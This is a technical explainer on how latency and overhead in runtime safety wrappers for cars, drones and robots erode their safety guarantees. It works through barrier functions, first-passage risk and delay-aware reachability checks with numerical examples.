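# Intervention latency and computational overhead in runtime safety checks

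## What a safety wrapper does and where its time goes

A safety wrapper is a component between an agent and its environment. The agent proposes an action, and the wrapper checks it and either lets it pass or blocks, corrects or replaces it. Engineers add wrappers to agents whose behaviour they cannot prove safe in advance, such as a neural network that steers a car or a human pilot who may lose consciousness. Control engineers call this arrangement a safety filter or run time assurance, while it is called a shield in reinforcement learning and a guard when used around language-model agents.

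A safety check takes time, and the environment usually changes while it runs. Intervention latency is the time from the observation a check uses to the moment its result changes what the system does. Computational overhead is the extra computing time and resources the check adds to each decision. Latency can be low even when overhead is high, since a heavy check on its own processor may add little delay, while a trivial check queued behind other jobs finishes late. Nobody can predict exactly what state a random environment will be in when the result takes effect. A late result may allow an action that has become dangerous or trigger a correction that no longer helps, and at some latency the wrapped agent may fail as often as it would without the wrapper.

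### The parts of a wrapper

Control engineers call the untrusted agent the nominal controller. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides the wrapper around it into a monitor, a fallback and an intervention scheme. The monitor checks whether a proposed action preserves safety. The fallback is a trusted way of controlling the system. The intervention scheme overrides the proposed action when the monitor flags it.

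The guarantee that these parts provide together follows by induction. Suppose the system starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe. The monitor passes an action only if the next state has the same property. Otherwise the fallback takes over, which also preserves the property. The system therefore always stays in states from which the fallback can keep it safe, whatever the nominal controller proposes. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, count this independence from the nominal controller as a main attraction of the method, because engineers can replace the controller without verifying the wrapper again. But each step of the induction assumes that the action takes effect in the state the monitor examined, and latency breaks that assumption.

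Which fallback is suitable depends on the machine. A car can brake to a standstill, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so it may circle in clear air instead. For a spacecraft, Hobbs and colleagues suggest a safe orbit. Stopping can also do harm. A legged robot that freezes in mid-stride can fall over, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot systems.

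### Why the wrapper must act early

The safe set contains all states in which no safety rule is broken. For a car that drives towards a wall, these are all the states in which it has not hit the wall. Hobbs and colleagues imagine the car two feet away and moving at 100 miles per hour. It is still in the safe set, and nothing can save it. It has left the recoverable set, the safe states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. (The literature is not uniform on these words. Hobbs and colleagues call the larger set the "constraint set" and reserve "safe set" for the smaller one.)

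At speed v and with braking deceleration a, the car needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so a state is recoverable only if the distance d to the wall is at least that. With a deceleration of 8 m/s², the edge of the recoverable set is 25 m from the wall at 20 m/s and 100 m from it at 40 m/s. The wrapper has to act at or before this edge, because at the edge of the safe set the car is already hitting the wall. Wang and colleagues computed the same effect for a small vehicle on a race track, where the region from which it can stay on the track shrinks inwards as its speed rises.

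The recoverable set also depends on the fallback. A fallback that brakes at only 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop from the same 20 m/s, so the wrapper must forbid states that a harder-braking fallback would have allowed. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of such wrappers' caution to this dependence. The wrappers often judge safety by whether a backup manoeuvre is feasible, so they may interrupt a nominal controller that would have stayed safe on its own.

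### How the monitor judges an action

One way to judge an action is to compute the reachable set, the set of all states the system can be in after a given time, under any allowed inputs and disturbances. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and its acceleration can be anything from −8 to +3 m/s², it will have covered between 2.72 and 2.83 m after 0.14 seconds, and between 16 and 21.5 m after a full second. If no state in the set breaks a safety rule at any time up to the chosen horizon, the action is safe for that long. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, ran such a test on a one-tenth-scale racing car in every control period, the fixed interval between two successive decisions of a digital controller. Exact reachable sets are rarely computable for realistic machines, so they used boxes guaranteed to contain the set. This method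 never misses a collision that the model allows, but the boxes can touch an obstacle that the true set avoids, and then the wrapper intervenes unnecessarily. Calculating backwards from failures gives the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which no control can prevent failure. Engineers usually compute the tube beforehand and look the answer up at run time because, as Gao and colleagues note, the computation required on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

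A control barrier function gives a test that takes less computation at run time. The function h depends on the state and is positive inside the set that the wrapper protects and zero on its edge. The controller must keep h's rate of change at or above −αh, where α is a positive constant (the general theory allows other increasing functions of h). Far from the edge h may drop quickly, and at the edge it may not drop at all. For the braking car a suitable choice is h = d − v²/(2a), the distance left after a full stop. The condition then sets a maximum acceleration of a(αh/v − 1). With α equal to 1 per second and the car at 20 m/s, this maximum is 0 at 45 m from the wall, −4 m/s² at 35 m, and full braking, −8 m/s², at 25 m. Wang and colleagues point out that a controller is easy to build once such a function exists, but finding one is hard. More relevant here, Gao and colleagues note that a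 guarantee proved for continuous time does not automatically hold for a controller that samples the state or acts with a delay.

### Switching, projection and masking

The oldest style of intervention hands control over completely. In the Simplex architecture, a switching rule passes control from the nominal controller to a simple, verified one when danger threatens. Musau and colleagues repeat a common comparison with a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and set of brakes. The switching rule is the hard part, because a wrapper that always used the safe controller would be perfectly safe but useless. Our car could coast under its nominal controller until 25 m from the wall, and then the fallback would brake with full force. Handing control back needs a rule too. If the nominal controller keeps steering for the edge, the system can switch rapidly back and forth, so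 Musau and colleagues returned control only after the nominal controller had proposed safe actions for 30 control periods (1.5 seconds).

Projection selects the permitted action closest to the proposed one. The wrapper finds it by solving a small optimisation problem, often with a barrier function as the constraint. At 35 m, where the nominal controller would coast, projection replaces an acceleration of 0 with −4 m/s². The car starts to slow earlier and more gently than under Simplex. For many systems the problem is a quadratic programme, which a computer can solve in real time. The problem may have no solution, for instance when the required braking exceeds what the brakes can deliver, and the wrapper then needs a fallback.

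Masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Gao and colleagues call this preemptive shielding, in contrast to post-posed shielding, which corrects a choice already made. Masking suits agents with few possible actions. If the car could only accelerate, coast or brake fully, a mask built on the same barrier would allow only full braking at 35 m, which is harsher than the projected action. Because the check runs before the choice, the mask becomes more out of date while the agent is choosing.

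### One decision on the clock

The following timeline uses invented but plausible durations for a car with a control period of 50 milliseconds. Times are counted from when the sensor takes its measurement.

| Stage | Duration | Clock at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readout and state estimate | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Queue before the check | 10 ms | 30 ms |
| Check | 35 ms | 65 ms |
| Wait for the next control period | 35 ms | 100 ms |
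| Brakes build up force | 40 ms | 140 ms |

The intervention latency is 140 ms, and the check accounts for a quarter of it. At 20 m/s the car covers 2.8 m in that time, so if the wrapper triggers exactly at the 25 m mark, the car starts braking at 22.2 m and hits the wall. By the definitions of Gao and colleagues, latency ends at 65 ms, when the result is ready, and the observation is 100 ms old when the command goes out. They also warn that the durations of overlapping stages cannot simply be added.

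A faster check does not always help. In this example, cutting it from 35 to 25 ms gains nothing, because the verdict still arrives after the tick at 50 ms and is not used until the one at 100 ms. Cutting it to 15 ms saves a whole period, because the verdict is then ready for the 50 ms tick. *PhyAI* (2026), which gives a similar breakdown for robot control models, notes that the time for sensing and actuation remains however fast the model becomes. A hazard that appears just after one measurement is also not picked up until the next, and that delay comes before the timed interval begins.

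Queues can cause more harm than slow checks. If every check takes 60 ms and a new observation arrives every 50 ms, the wrapper falls 10 ms further behind with each decision, and after five seconds it is checking a state that is about a second old. Another survey with the same short title, *Physical AI* (2026), suggests skipping queued observations that are no longer useful for the current decision.

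The control period alone is therefore a poor guide to how old the information behind an action is. Many robot controllers compute a series of actions from one observation. Gao and colleagues work through a case with 100 ms of computation and a new action every 20 ms. The observation is 100 ms old at the first action, 120 ms old at the second, and 20 ms older at each later action until the robot replans.

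### Throughput, averages and deadlines

A system's throughput, the number of results it delivers per second, can improve much more than its latency, the time one result takes. Gao and colleagues cite a robot model, OpenVLA-OFT, whose designers raised throughput from 4.2 to 109.7 actions per second, a factor of 26. The time per request fell only by a factor of about three, from 0.240 to 0.073 seconds, and the rest of the throughput gain came from returning many actions per request. Similarly, a safety wrapper that checks proposals in batches can process more of them per second, but a dangerous proposal may wait longer than before.

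Average latency can hide the slow checks that matter. If a check usually takes 20 ms but one in a thousand takes 500 ms, the mean is only about 20.5 ms. At 20 decisions per second, a slow check occurs about every 50 seconds, and a car moving at 20 m/s travels 10 m before it finishes. Gao and colleagues therefore set a deadline D and require the probability that the whole path from sensor to actuator exceeds it to stay below a tolerated limit. D depends on the car's speed, its stopping distance and its distance from the obstacle. A car 30 m from the wall that needs 25 m to stop has 5 m to spare, which gives it 250 ms at 20 m/s.

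Fast code alone is not enough to meet every deadline. Musau and colleagues accepted a verdict only after the entire safety check had finished, because a partial check proves nothing. Their car ran on ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee when a task will run, so their software estimated whether another refinement would fit into the remaining time and stopped if it would not. They still accepted an occasional missed deadline. A wrapper therefore needs a rule for what to do when a verdict is not ready in time. Gao and colleagues propose giving every series of actions an expiry time. After that time, the system withholds the remaining actions until a new check approves them and uses a fallback in the meantime.

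### Blocking and concurrent checks

A blocking check holds the action back until the verdict arrives, while a concurrent check lets the action start and cuts it short if the verdict is negative. Suppose the nominal controller commands an acceleration of 3 m/s² when the car should brake. A blocking check keeps the car from speeding up at all, but with a concurrent check it accelerates for perhaps 0.14 seconds before the brakes take over, gains 0.42 m/s, and needs 26.1 m to stop instead of 25 m. The extra distance may be acceptable if it means the machine never has to pause. But a concurrent check comes too late for an action that nobody can undo, such as dropping a load, because the action starts before the verdict arrives.

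Blocking is safe only if the system stays safe while it waits for the verdict. During the wait, something still controls the system, usually the previous command. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis method that Gao and colleagues describe, therefore counts a missing or late command as a possible unsafe action. Blocking also doesn't update the observation, so the approved action still takes effect in a later state than the one the monitor examined.

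### Whether the world waits

Many simulators stop their clock while the computer works, so a safety check that took ten minutes would score as well as one that took a millisecond. *When Delay Meets Drift* (Liu and Thapa Magar, 2026), a study of slow robot control, avoided this problem by imitating delay with old observations. It fed them to π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into arm movements. With the camera in its familiar position, 400 ms of delay raised the share of episodes with a safety violation (a bystander object knocked more than 2 cm, or a push of more than 150 newtons) from 4.5 to 8 per cent. With the camera turned by 60 degrees, the same delay raised it from 21.5 to 58.5 per cent. The experiment covered one model in simulation, and the delay was in the controller, with no safety check involved. The paper's explanation is that delay and a harder scene use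 up the same safety margin, and harm begins when none is left. This should also apply to wrappers, so a latency that passes a test in an easy scene may fail in a difficult one.

A falling aircraft is at the opposite extreme from a paused simulator. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. His aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, or more than 900 feet for every second of delay. His instructor, watching from another jet, radioed him to recover as the aircraft passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. At about the third call, the automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Most wrapped systems fall between these extremes, including language-model agents, whose checks can take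 seconds while other people change the same files. When part of the motion is random, speed alone is not enough to predict how far the state will move before the verdict takes effect.

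## How far a random system moves during a check

A wrapper can allow in advance for the 2.8 m that the car covers during the intervention latency, because the car's speed is steady. A drone that hovers beside a wall in gusty wind is harder to predict. By the time a verdict takes effect it may be nearer the wall, further away or almost where it was. One equation describes both machines:

dx = −v dt + σ dW

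Here x is the distance to the hazard, and dx is its change over a very short time dt. The first term, the drift, shortens the distance at a steady speed v. The second term is noise of strength σ, where dW is a new random number for each interval, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance dt. A path built from these random steps is called Brownian motion or a Wiener process. For a machine with momentum, x should instead be the distance to the edge of the recoverable set.

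### Drift and spread

Over an intervention latency τ, the drift adds up to vτ. The random steps partly cancel one another. Because they are independent, their variances add, so the random displacement has variance σ²τ and standard deviation σ√τ. This is why σ is measured in metres per square root of a second. Quadrupling the latency quadruples the drift but only doubles the standard deviation. With σ = 0.2 m/√s, the standard deviation is 2 cm after 0.01 s, 6.3 cm after 0.1 s and 12.6 cm after 0.4 s.

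Noise therefore outweighs drift until the latency τ reaches σ²/v², after which drift is larger. This threshold is 0.16 s for a drone that drifts towards the wall at 0.5 m/s. For a car at 20 m/s with the same σ, it is 0.1 ms, so the car's drift matters far more than its noise at any realistic latency. A wrapper that knows v can also correct for the drift, but no wrapper can correct for noise that has not happened yet.

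The square-root law assumes that successive displacements are independent. A real drone has mass, so a gust changes its speed before it changes its position. If the noise acts on the acceleration instead, the spread in position grows with τ to the power 3/2, and four times the latency gives eight times the spread. Over longer times, drag damps the random speeds, and the square-root law is roughly accurate again. The figures below all use the square-root law.

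### The chance of touching the edge

Safety depends on the first-passage probability, the probability that a random process crosses a boundary at least once within a given time. Suppose the drone is a distance m from the edge when the sensor takes its measurement, and v is zero. The probability that it is beyond the edge when the verdict takes effect is Φ(−m/(σ√τ)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This omits paths that cross the edge and return before the verdict takes effect.

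The reflection principle supplies them. Take a path that first reaches the edge at some moment T before τ. From T onwards the noise is as likely to push the drone one way as the other, so every continuation has an equally likely mirror image on the other side of the edge. Half of the paths that touch the edge therefore end beyond it, and half end on the safe side. Since a path cannot end beyond the edge without touching it, the probability of touching is twice the probability of ending beyond:

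P = 2Φ(−m/(σ√τ))

MIT's lecture notes *The Reflection Principle. The Distribution of the Maximum. Brownian motion with drift* (2013) give this proof. The one delicate step is that the path behaves like a new Brownian motion from the random time T, just as it does from any fixed time. The notes state this step without proving it.

When σ is 0.2 m/√s and m is 0.2 m, a latency of 0.1 s puts the edge 3.16 standard deviations away, and the crossing probability is about 0.16 per cent. Quadrupling the latency to 0.4 s puts the edge only 1.58 standard deviations away and raises the probability by a factor of about 70, to about 11 per cent. Because the formula depends only on the ratio m/(σ√τ), doubling the margin to 0.4 m brings the probability back to 0.16 per cent.

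A drone can touch the edge between two observations that both show it on the safe side. If it starts at distance m from the edge and ends at distance e, the probability that it touched the edge on the way is exp(−2me/(σ²τ)). *STAT253/317 Lecture 25*, Huang's notes for a course at the University of Chicago, derives this formula. For a drone that starts 20 cm from the edge and is 5 cm from it 0.4 s later, the probability is 29 per cent. A test that checks the state only once per control period can miss these excursions, which makes the wrapper look safer than it is.

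With drift the mirror argument fails, because after T the drone is more likely to go one way than the other. Huang gets round this by showing that drift has no influence on the route once the start and the end of a path are fixed. The formula for two observations therefore still holds, and it only remains to average it over the end points that the drift makes likely. The result is

P = Φ((vτ − m)/(σ√τ)) + exp(2vm/σ²) · Φ(−(m + vτ)/(σ√τ))

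The first term is the probability that the drone is beyond the edge at time τ, and the second is the probability that it crossed and came back. With v = 0 the terms are equal and the earlier formula returns. For a margin of 0.2 m and the same noise, the crossing probabilities are:

| Latency | No drift | Drift of 0.1 m/s | Drift of 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.16% | 0.26% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 s | 2.5% | 4.1% | 19% |
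| 0.4 s | 11% | 18% | 62% |

In the last cell, the drift alone uses up the whole 20 cm margin. Doubling the margin is no longer enough, because it leaves a risk of 8 per cent at 0.4 s, compared with 1.5 per cent at 0.1 s with the original margin. At 0.1 s, 5 cm of the margin covered the drift and 15 cm covered the noise. At 0.4 s, the drift allowance has to grow fourfold, to 20 cm, and the noise allowance twofold, to 30 cm. The resulting 50 cm margin gives a risk of 1.3 per cent.

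The formula also covers a retreating drone, for which v is negative. If the fallback moves the drone away from the edge at speed w, the probability that it ever touches the edge (the limit as τ grows) is exp(−2wm/σ²). For a retreat at 0.5 m/s from 0.2 m, this is 0.67 per cent. Some risk therefore remains after a verdict takes effect, and a late verdict increases it because the retreat begins closer to the edge.

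### Bounded and unbounded noise

If gusts could never move the drone faster than 0.5 m/s, it would travel at most 5 cm in 0.1 s, and a margin of 6 cm would rule out a crossing. Such a guarantee holds only if the bound is correct. Gaussian noise has no largest value, so no margin brings the risk to zero. With a margin of 0.4 m and a latency of 0.1 s, the crossing probability is about one in four billion, which is negligible for a single check.

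Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* that known bounds on noise are uncommon in practice and make controllers too cautious. They therefore work with noise that may be unbounded, and state that the system will then leave its safe set in finite time with probability one, whatever the controller does. This is true of a drone that works in a room, because its chance of leaving in each step never falls below some positive value. It is not true of the retreating drone above, which gets ever further from the wall and in 99.3 per cent of cases never touches it. But most machines have to work near their hazards, and for these it is more useful to estimate how likely a failure is within a stated time.

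### A guarantee with probability one that did not hold

For a while, control barrier functions seemed to offer more. They require the rate of change of h to stay at or above −αh, but a noisy h has no ordinary rate of change. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) used the expected rate instead, with α equal to 1. The expected rate includes a correction for the curvature of h, because noise shifts the average of a curved function. Clark's Theorem 3 stated that a system that starts in the safe set and always meets this condition stays there for all time with probability one. At least five later works relied on this theorem.

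*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023), which Clark himself co-wrote, shows that the theorem is false. ("Zero" refers to functions that fall to zero at the edge of the safe set, like those described so far.) The counterexample is Brownian motion with no drift and no control, and h(x) = x. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which is greater than −h wherever h is positive, so the condition holds throughout the inside of the safe set. A Brownian path that starts at zero is normally distributed around zero at any later time, so it is negative with probability one half, whereas the theorem implies that it never becomes negative. The hovering drone with v = 0 is the same case with weaker noise. It meets Clark's condition at every moment inside the safe set, but has an 11 per cent chance of crossing the edge within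 0.4 s.

Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, had already noticed that the theorem contradicted another published result. In their example, which is close to a safety wrapper, a nominal command pushes the system towards the edge and a barrier condition adds a correction. Exactly at the edge, the correction cancels the push, leaving only noise, which can carry the system out.

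Clark tries to bound h from below by comparing it with a constructed process U. The proof takes a small positive level θ, no higher than the starting value of h, and divides time at the moments when h crosses θ. U starts at θ. While h is above θ, U stays constant. While h is below θ, U receives the same noise as h and also drifts downwards at rate θ. In those intervals the expected rate of change of h is at least −h, which is at least −θ, so h cannot drop below U. By induction over the intervals, Clark concludes that h is never less than U. The average of U falls by at most θ per unit of time, and from this Clark derives that the probability of U dropping below −ε before time t is at most θt/ε. Choosing a small enough θ makes this bound arbitrarily small.

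The mistake is in the induction, which covers every interval in the sequence, but the intervals together need not cover all of time. After a Brownian path touches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in any interval that follows, however short. As So and colleagues prove, all the crossing times from the first contact onwards therefore coincide. The induction then runs through infinitely many intervals of zero length without getting past the moment of contact, so it cannot rule out a later fall through zero.

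A stronger condition does give safety with probability one. Using a new argument that avoids the crossing times, So and colleagues prove this for reciprocal barrier functions, which grow to infinity at the edge. For the drone, this means that when it is close to the edge, at distance h, the controller must push it away at a speed of at least roughly σ²/h. With σ = 0.2 m/√s, that is 0.4 m/s at 10 cm, 4 m/s at 1 cm and 40 m/s at 1 mm. No motor can keep this up all the way to the edge. Even a push that becomes infinite at the edge can fail if it grows too slowly. A push proportional to 1/√h still lets the drone through with positive probability, while one of at least σ²/(2h) never does.

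Latency rules out this remedy even for a machine with unlimited power, because the push has to respond to the distance at every instant. Until the next verdict takes effect, the command is based on an old distance and cannot grow as the drone gets closer. During that time the ordinary first-passage formula applies, so the crossing probability is above zero for any margin.

### Small risks over many checks

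A risk of 0.16 per cent per check accumulates because a wrapper makes many checks. Mestres and colleagues show that if the probability of breaking the barrier condition is at most δ in every step, whatever safe state the step starts from, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^H. Suppose the drone makes ten checks a second and begins each one 0.2 m from the edge, with a latency of 0.1 s. The chance of at least one crossing then passes one half after 443 checks, or about 44 seconds, and reaches 79 per cent after 1,000 checks. With a latency of 0.4 s, the risk per check is 11 per cent, and the chance of a crossing passes one half after six checks.

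By the same bound, keeping the total risk below ε over H steps requires a risk per step of no more than 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/H). For a total of 1 per cent over an hour, or 36,000 checks, this allows about one crossing in 3.6 million checks. In the Gaussian model, moving the edge of intervention from 0.20 to about 0.32 m is enough to meet this limit, because it cuts the risk per check by a factor of more than 5,000.

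That trade-off depends on the normal distribution being accurate far out in its tail, where engineers have hardly any data. Mestres and colleagues also derive a condition that needs only the mean and variance of the noise. For the same risk per step, it can require the expected distance from the edge after a step to be about 1,900 standard deviations, compared with five for a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 6.3 cm, those distances are 120 m and 32 cm. The larger one is based on the worst distribution with that variance, which real gusts are unlikely to follow. But some gusts are stronger than a normal distribution would predict, so the safe margin is somewhere between the two and can't be calculated from the formula alone.

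A drone's distance from the wall varies from check to check, and the dangerous checks are those made close to it. In the Gaussian model, one check that starts at 0.2 m carries as much risk as six million that start at 0.4 m. The number of checks in a flight is therefore a poor measure of its risk unless the distances are also known. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) gives upper bounds on the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps that are linear in the starting value of h. These bounds are easy to compute, but a linear function cannot match how steeply the risk falls with distance.

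The wrapper's estimate of the distance is also inexact. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (2026) splits the risk into two parts: the estimated value of h may fall below a chosen threshold, or the estimate may stay above the threshold while the true value is already negative. A higher threshold makes the first more likely and the second less likely, so the designer looks for the threshold that minimises the sum of the two probabilities. For the hovering drone, the variance of an unbiased, normally distributed sensor error adds to the variance of the motion. With the motion unchanged, an error with a standard deviation of 5 cm raises the crossing probability at a latency of 0.1 s from 0.16 to 1.3 per cent.

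### When the latency is random too

Now suppose that latency varies, with 95 per cent of checks taking effect after 0.08 s and 5 per cent after 0.48 s. The mean is still 0.1 s, for which the formula gives a crossing probability of 0.16 per cent. But the drone's crossing probability is 0.04 per cent during a fast check and 14.9 per cent during a slow one, so the weighted average is 0.78 per cent, about five times as high. The slow checks contribute 95 per cent of that risk.

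To improve this wrapper, an engineer could speed up the typical check or put a limit on the slow ones. The table compares the two options, again with a margin of 0.2 m and no drift.

| Fast checks (95%) | Slow checks (5%) | Mean latency | Crossing probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 s | 0.48 s | 0.100 s | 0.78% |
| 0.04 s | 0.48 s | 0.062 s | 0.74% |
| 0.08 s | 0.20 s | 0.086 s | 0.17% |

Halving the typical latency barely reduces the risk. Limiting the slow checks to 0.2 s, perhaps by starting the fallback if no verdict has arrived by then, removes more than three quarters of the risk, even though the mean latency is higher than in the second row. A benchmark that reported only mean latency would therefore rank the riskier wrapper above the safer one.

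Variation in latency raises the average risk because the first-passage curve is almost flat at short latencies and then rises more and more steeply, so a slow check adds more risk than several fast ones save. This holds up to the latency at which the curve is steepest, m²/(3σ²), which follows from the density of the crossing time in MIT's notes. For the drone, this is a third of a second. Beyond that point the curve flattens again, and variation around the mean can lower the average risk. Few engineers would accept latencies that long, though, because a fixed latency of a third of a second already gives a crossing probability of 8 per cent per check.

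The calculation also assumes that slow checks occur as often near the wall as anywhere else. A check may well take longer when it has to consider more obstacles, in which case slow checks will cluster where the margin is small. If one check in four is slow when the drone is 0.2 m from the edge, the crossing probability there is 3.8 per cent, even if only one check in twenty is slow over the whole flight. Latency measurements are therefore most informative when they include the distance to the hazard at each check.

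## Checking the state in which the action will land

To restore the guarantee that latency breaks, a wrapper can predict what state the system will be in when the verdict takes effect, and check the action from that state. If disturbances have known limits, the prediction is a set that certainly contains the true state, but if they are random and unbounded, like the gusts that push the hovering drone, the set can contain the true state only with a chosen probability.

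### Reserving time for the check

Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, outline a procedure that treats computing time "in a formally correct manner". They take it from Schürmann, Kochdumper and Althoff (2018), in *Reachset Model Predictive Control for Disturbed Nonlinear Systems*. It has five steps:

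1. Reserve a computing time, t_comp, before the check begins.
2. Measure the state and list the committed commands, which the system will execute before the verdict can take effect.
3. Compute every state that the system can reach in t_comp under those commands and any allowed disturbance.
4. Use this set as the initial set of the check, and approve an action only if it is safe from every state in the set.
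5. Apply the verdict once t_comp has passed. If the check is still running, continue with the last certified plan or start the fallback.

The time has to be reserved first because the set in step 3 depends on it. Finishing the check early therefore doesn't let the system switch plans sooner. Schürmann and colleagues keep following the old plan until the reserved time is over, because they computed the new plan for the states the system can be in at that moment. The reserved time has to be long enough for slow checks.

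Despite its name, t_comp should cover the whole intervention latency, which in the first section's timeline was four times as long as the check itself.

### A robot in front of a wall

Suppose a robot is rolling towards a wall at 2 m/s. Its brakes can slow it at 2 m/s², but a disturbance such as a slope can change its acceleration by up to 0.5 m/s² in either direction, whatever the motors are doing. In the worst case the robot slows at only 1.5 m/s² and needs 2²/(2 × 1.5) = 1.33 m to stop. A check of the present state therefore accepts any distance above 1.33 m.

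If the check takes 0.2 s, the robot keeps following its last command during that time. The disturbance can speed it up or slow it down, so after 0.2 s it will have travelled 0.39 to 0.41 m and be moving at 1.9 to 2.1 m/s. In the worst of these states, it needs another 2.1²/(2 × 1.5) = 1.47 m to stop. A delay-aware check therefore requires 0.41 + 1.47 = 1.88 m. Of the extra 55 cm, 40 cm is the distance covered in 0.2 s at 2 m/s. The disturbance accounts for the other 15 cm, mostly because the robot may be moving faster when it starts to brake.

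The check of the present state wrongly passes the robot at any distance between 1.33 and 1.88 m from the wall. Suppose the robot is 1.6 m away when the sensor measures the distance. In the worst case, it is 1.19 m away and moving at 2.1 m/s when the brakes come on, and it hits the wall at 0.92 m/s. Tests on a level floor could easily miss this error, because without a disturbance the same robot stops 20 cm short of the wall.

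The required distance also depends on the commands in transit:

| Command in transit | t_comp = 0.1 s | t_comp = 0.2 s | t_comp = 0.4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 1.33 m | 1.33 m | 1.33 m |
| Coasting | 1.60 m | 1.88 m | 2.45 m |
| Accelerating at 1 m/s² | 1.75 m | 2.19 m | 3.17 m |

A robot that is already braking fully needs no extra distance, because the verdict could not make it stop any sooner. A delay-aware check therefore needs more than position and speed. A wrapper without a record of recent commands has to assume the worst possible one, so with a t_comp of 0.2 s it would stop a coasting robot at least 31 cm too early.

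The 1.88 m is enough only if the next command is to brake. If the wrapper instead approves another 0.2 s of coasting, the robot cannot brake until 0.4 s after the measurement, so it has to be 2.45 m from the wall when the measurement is taken. The check also has to include the time until the next verdict takes effect, because an approval commits the system until then.

### Following the old plan while computing the new one

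Schürmann and colleagues developed the procedure for model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly optimises a plan over a limited horizon and carries out only the beginning of it. They note that most versions ignore the time optimisation takes. Their controller always has an older plan that has passed a check, and follows it while computing the next one.

Every plan must end in a terminal region, a precomputed set of states from which a simple controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. If no new plan is ready in time, the system follows the old plan to its end and then switches to the simple controller. A badly chosen t_comp therefore makes the system perform worse but does not make it unsafe, provided that the system starts with a safe plan and disturbances stay within their assumed limits.

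Each cycle begins with a measurement, which gives a set of possible states because sensors are inexact. The controller discards any states that the previous cycle's prediction ruled out. From those that remain, it predicts where the system could be at the end of the reserved time under the old plan. That plan includes feedback that steers the system back towards the planned path, so the predicted set grows more slowly than it would under a fixed series of commands.

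Optimising over whole sets takes too long for fast systems, so the controller optimises a single path from the centre of the predicted set and keeps it a margin inside the limits. It estimates this margin from the size of the sets in the previous cycle. It then computes the reachable set around the new path and tests whether the whole set stays within the limits. If the margin is too small, the new plan fails the test and the controller continues with the old one. An overly large margin makes the new plan safe but less efficient than it could have been. The reserved time has to cover both the optimisation and the test.

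### What the shield's tests covered

Kochdumper and colleagues' wrapper, which they call a safety shield, corrects actions by projection. Testing actions one at a time would be slow, so the shield uses the reachable set for all available actions together. It represents this set as a polynomial zonotope, a curved shape described by a centre point and adjustable factors. Some of these factors also describe the action, so the shield can identify which actions lead into an obstacle. It then solves an optimisation problem to find the safe action closest to the agent's choice. In one example, the agent proposes the control values (−0.35, 1), and the closest safe pair is (−0.48, 1.2).

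The factors for noise and measurement error are separate, and an action counts as safe only if it is safe for all of their values. The calculation can include a set of possible starting states after t_comp in the same way. For nonlinear systems, however, a larger initial set makes the calculated reachable set less accurate, so the shield may reject even some actions that are safe from every state in the initial set.

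The main test used 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving problems. A learned driving agent collided in 10 of them without the shield and in none with it. The agent also reached its goal slightly more often with the shield, in 1,925 scenarios compared with 1,907. The optimisation took 0.043 s on average, and the car made a new plan every 0.4 s. Merging similar constraints cut the average to 0.035 s, but the agent reached its goal in one fewer scenario.

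The team also tested the shield on a real one-tenth-scale car with a top speed of 0.5 m/s. The trained agent crashed into an obstacle without the shield, but drove round it and reached the goal when the shield was on. The optimisation took an average of 0.14 s on the car's own computer, and the car started each new plan as soon as the previous computation finished.

The paper doesn't report reserving t_comp in any of these tests. It mentions the procedure only in its closing discussion, as something that designers "can apply". The traffic results therefore support the shield's geometry but not its treatment of delay. The optimisation alone took an average of 0.043 s. A car at 20 m/s travels 0.86 m in that time, and the results don't indicate whether the simulated traffic kept moving during the optimisation.

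The real car had a genuine delay, but at 0.5 m/s it moves at most 7 cm in 0.14 s, about a seventh of its own length. The full-size car in the first section's timeline had the same latency and covered 2.8 m. The team derived its bounds on noise and measurement error from recordings of the real car, and these bounds may already account for some of the 7 cm. The drive is encouraging evidence that the shield works at low speed, but it provides little evidence of how the shield would work on a car forty times as fast.

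### The barrier function at the predicted state

Computing a whole reachable set adds to the latency it is meant to cover, so many wrappers with control barrier functions predict a single state and allow for the prediction's error separately. Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020) give a simple version for digital controllers in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*. They assume that the delay is a whole number n of control periods, and they keep the last n commands in a buffer. In each period, the wrapper simulates the system through the buffered commands to predict the state in which the next command will take effect. It applies the barrier condition to that state to choose a command, which then replaces the oldest one in the buffer.

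The car from the first section, 35 m from the wall at 20 m/s, has an h of 10 m (the distance left after a full stop), so without latency its wrapper limits the acceleration to −4 m/s². Suppose the latency is 150 ms, or three control periods, and the car coasts in the meantime. The new command takes effect at 32 m, where h is 7 m and the correct limit is −5.2 m/s². If the car is still travelling at 20 m/s when it is 25 m from the wall, the predicted h is −3 m and the condition requires −9.2 m/s², which is more than the brakes' 8 m/s². To stop in time, the wrapper has to command full braking no later than 28 m from the wall.

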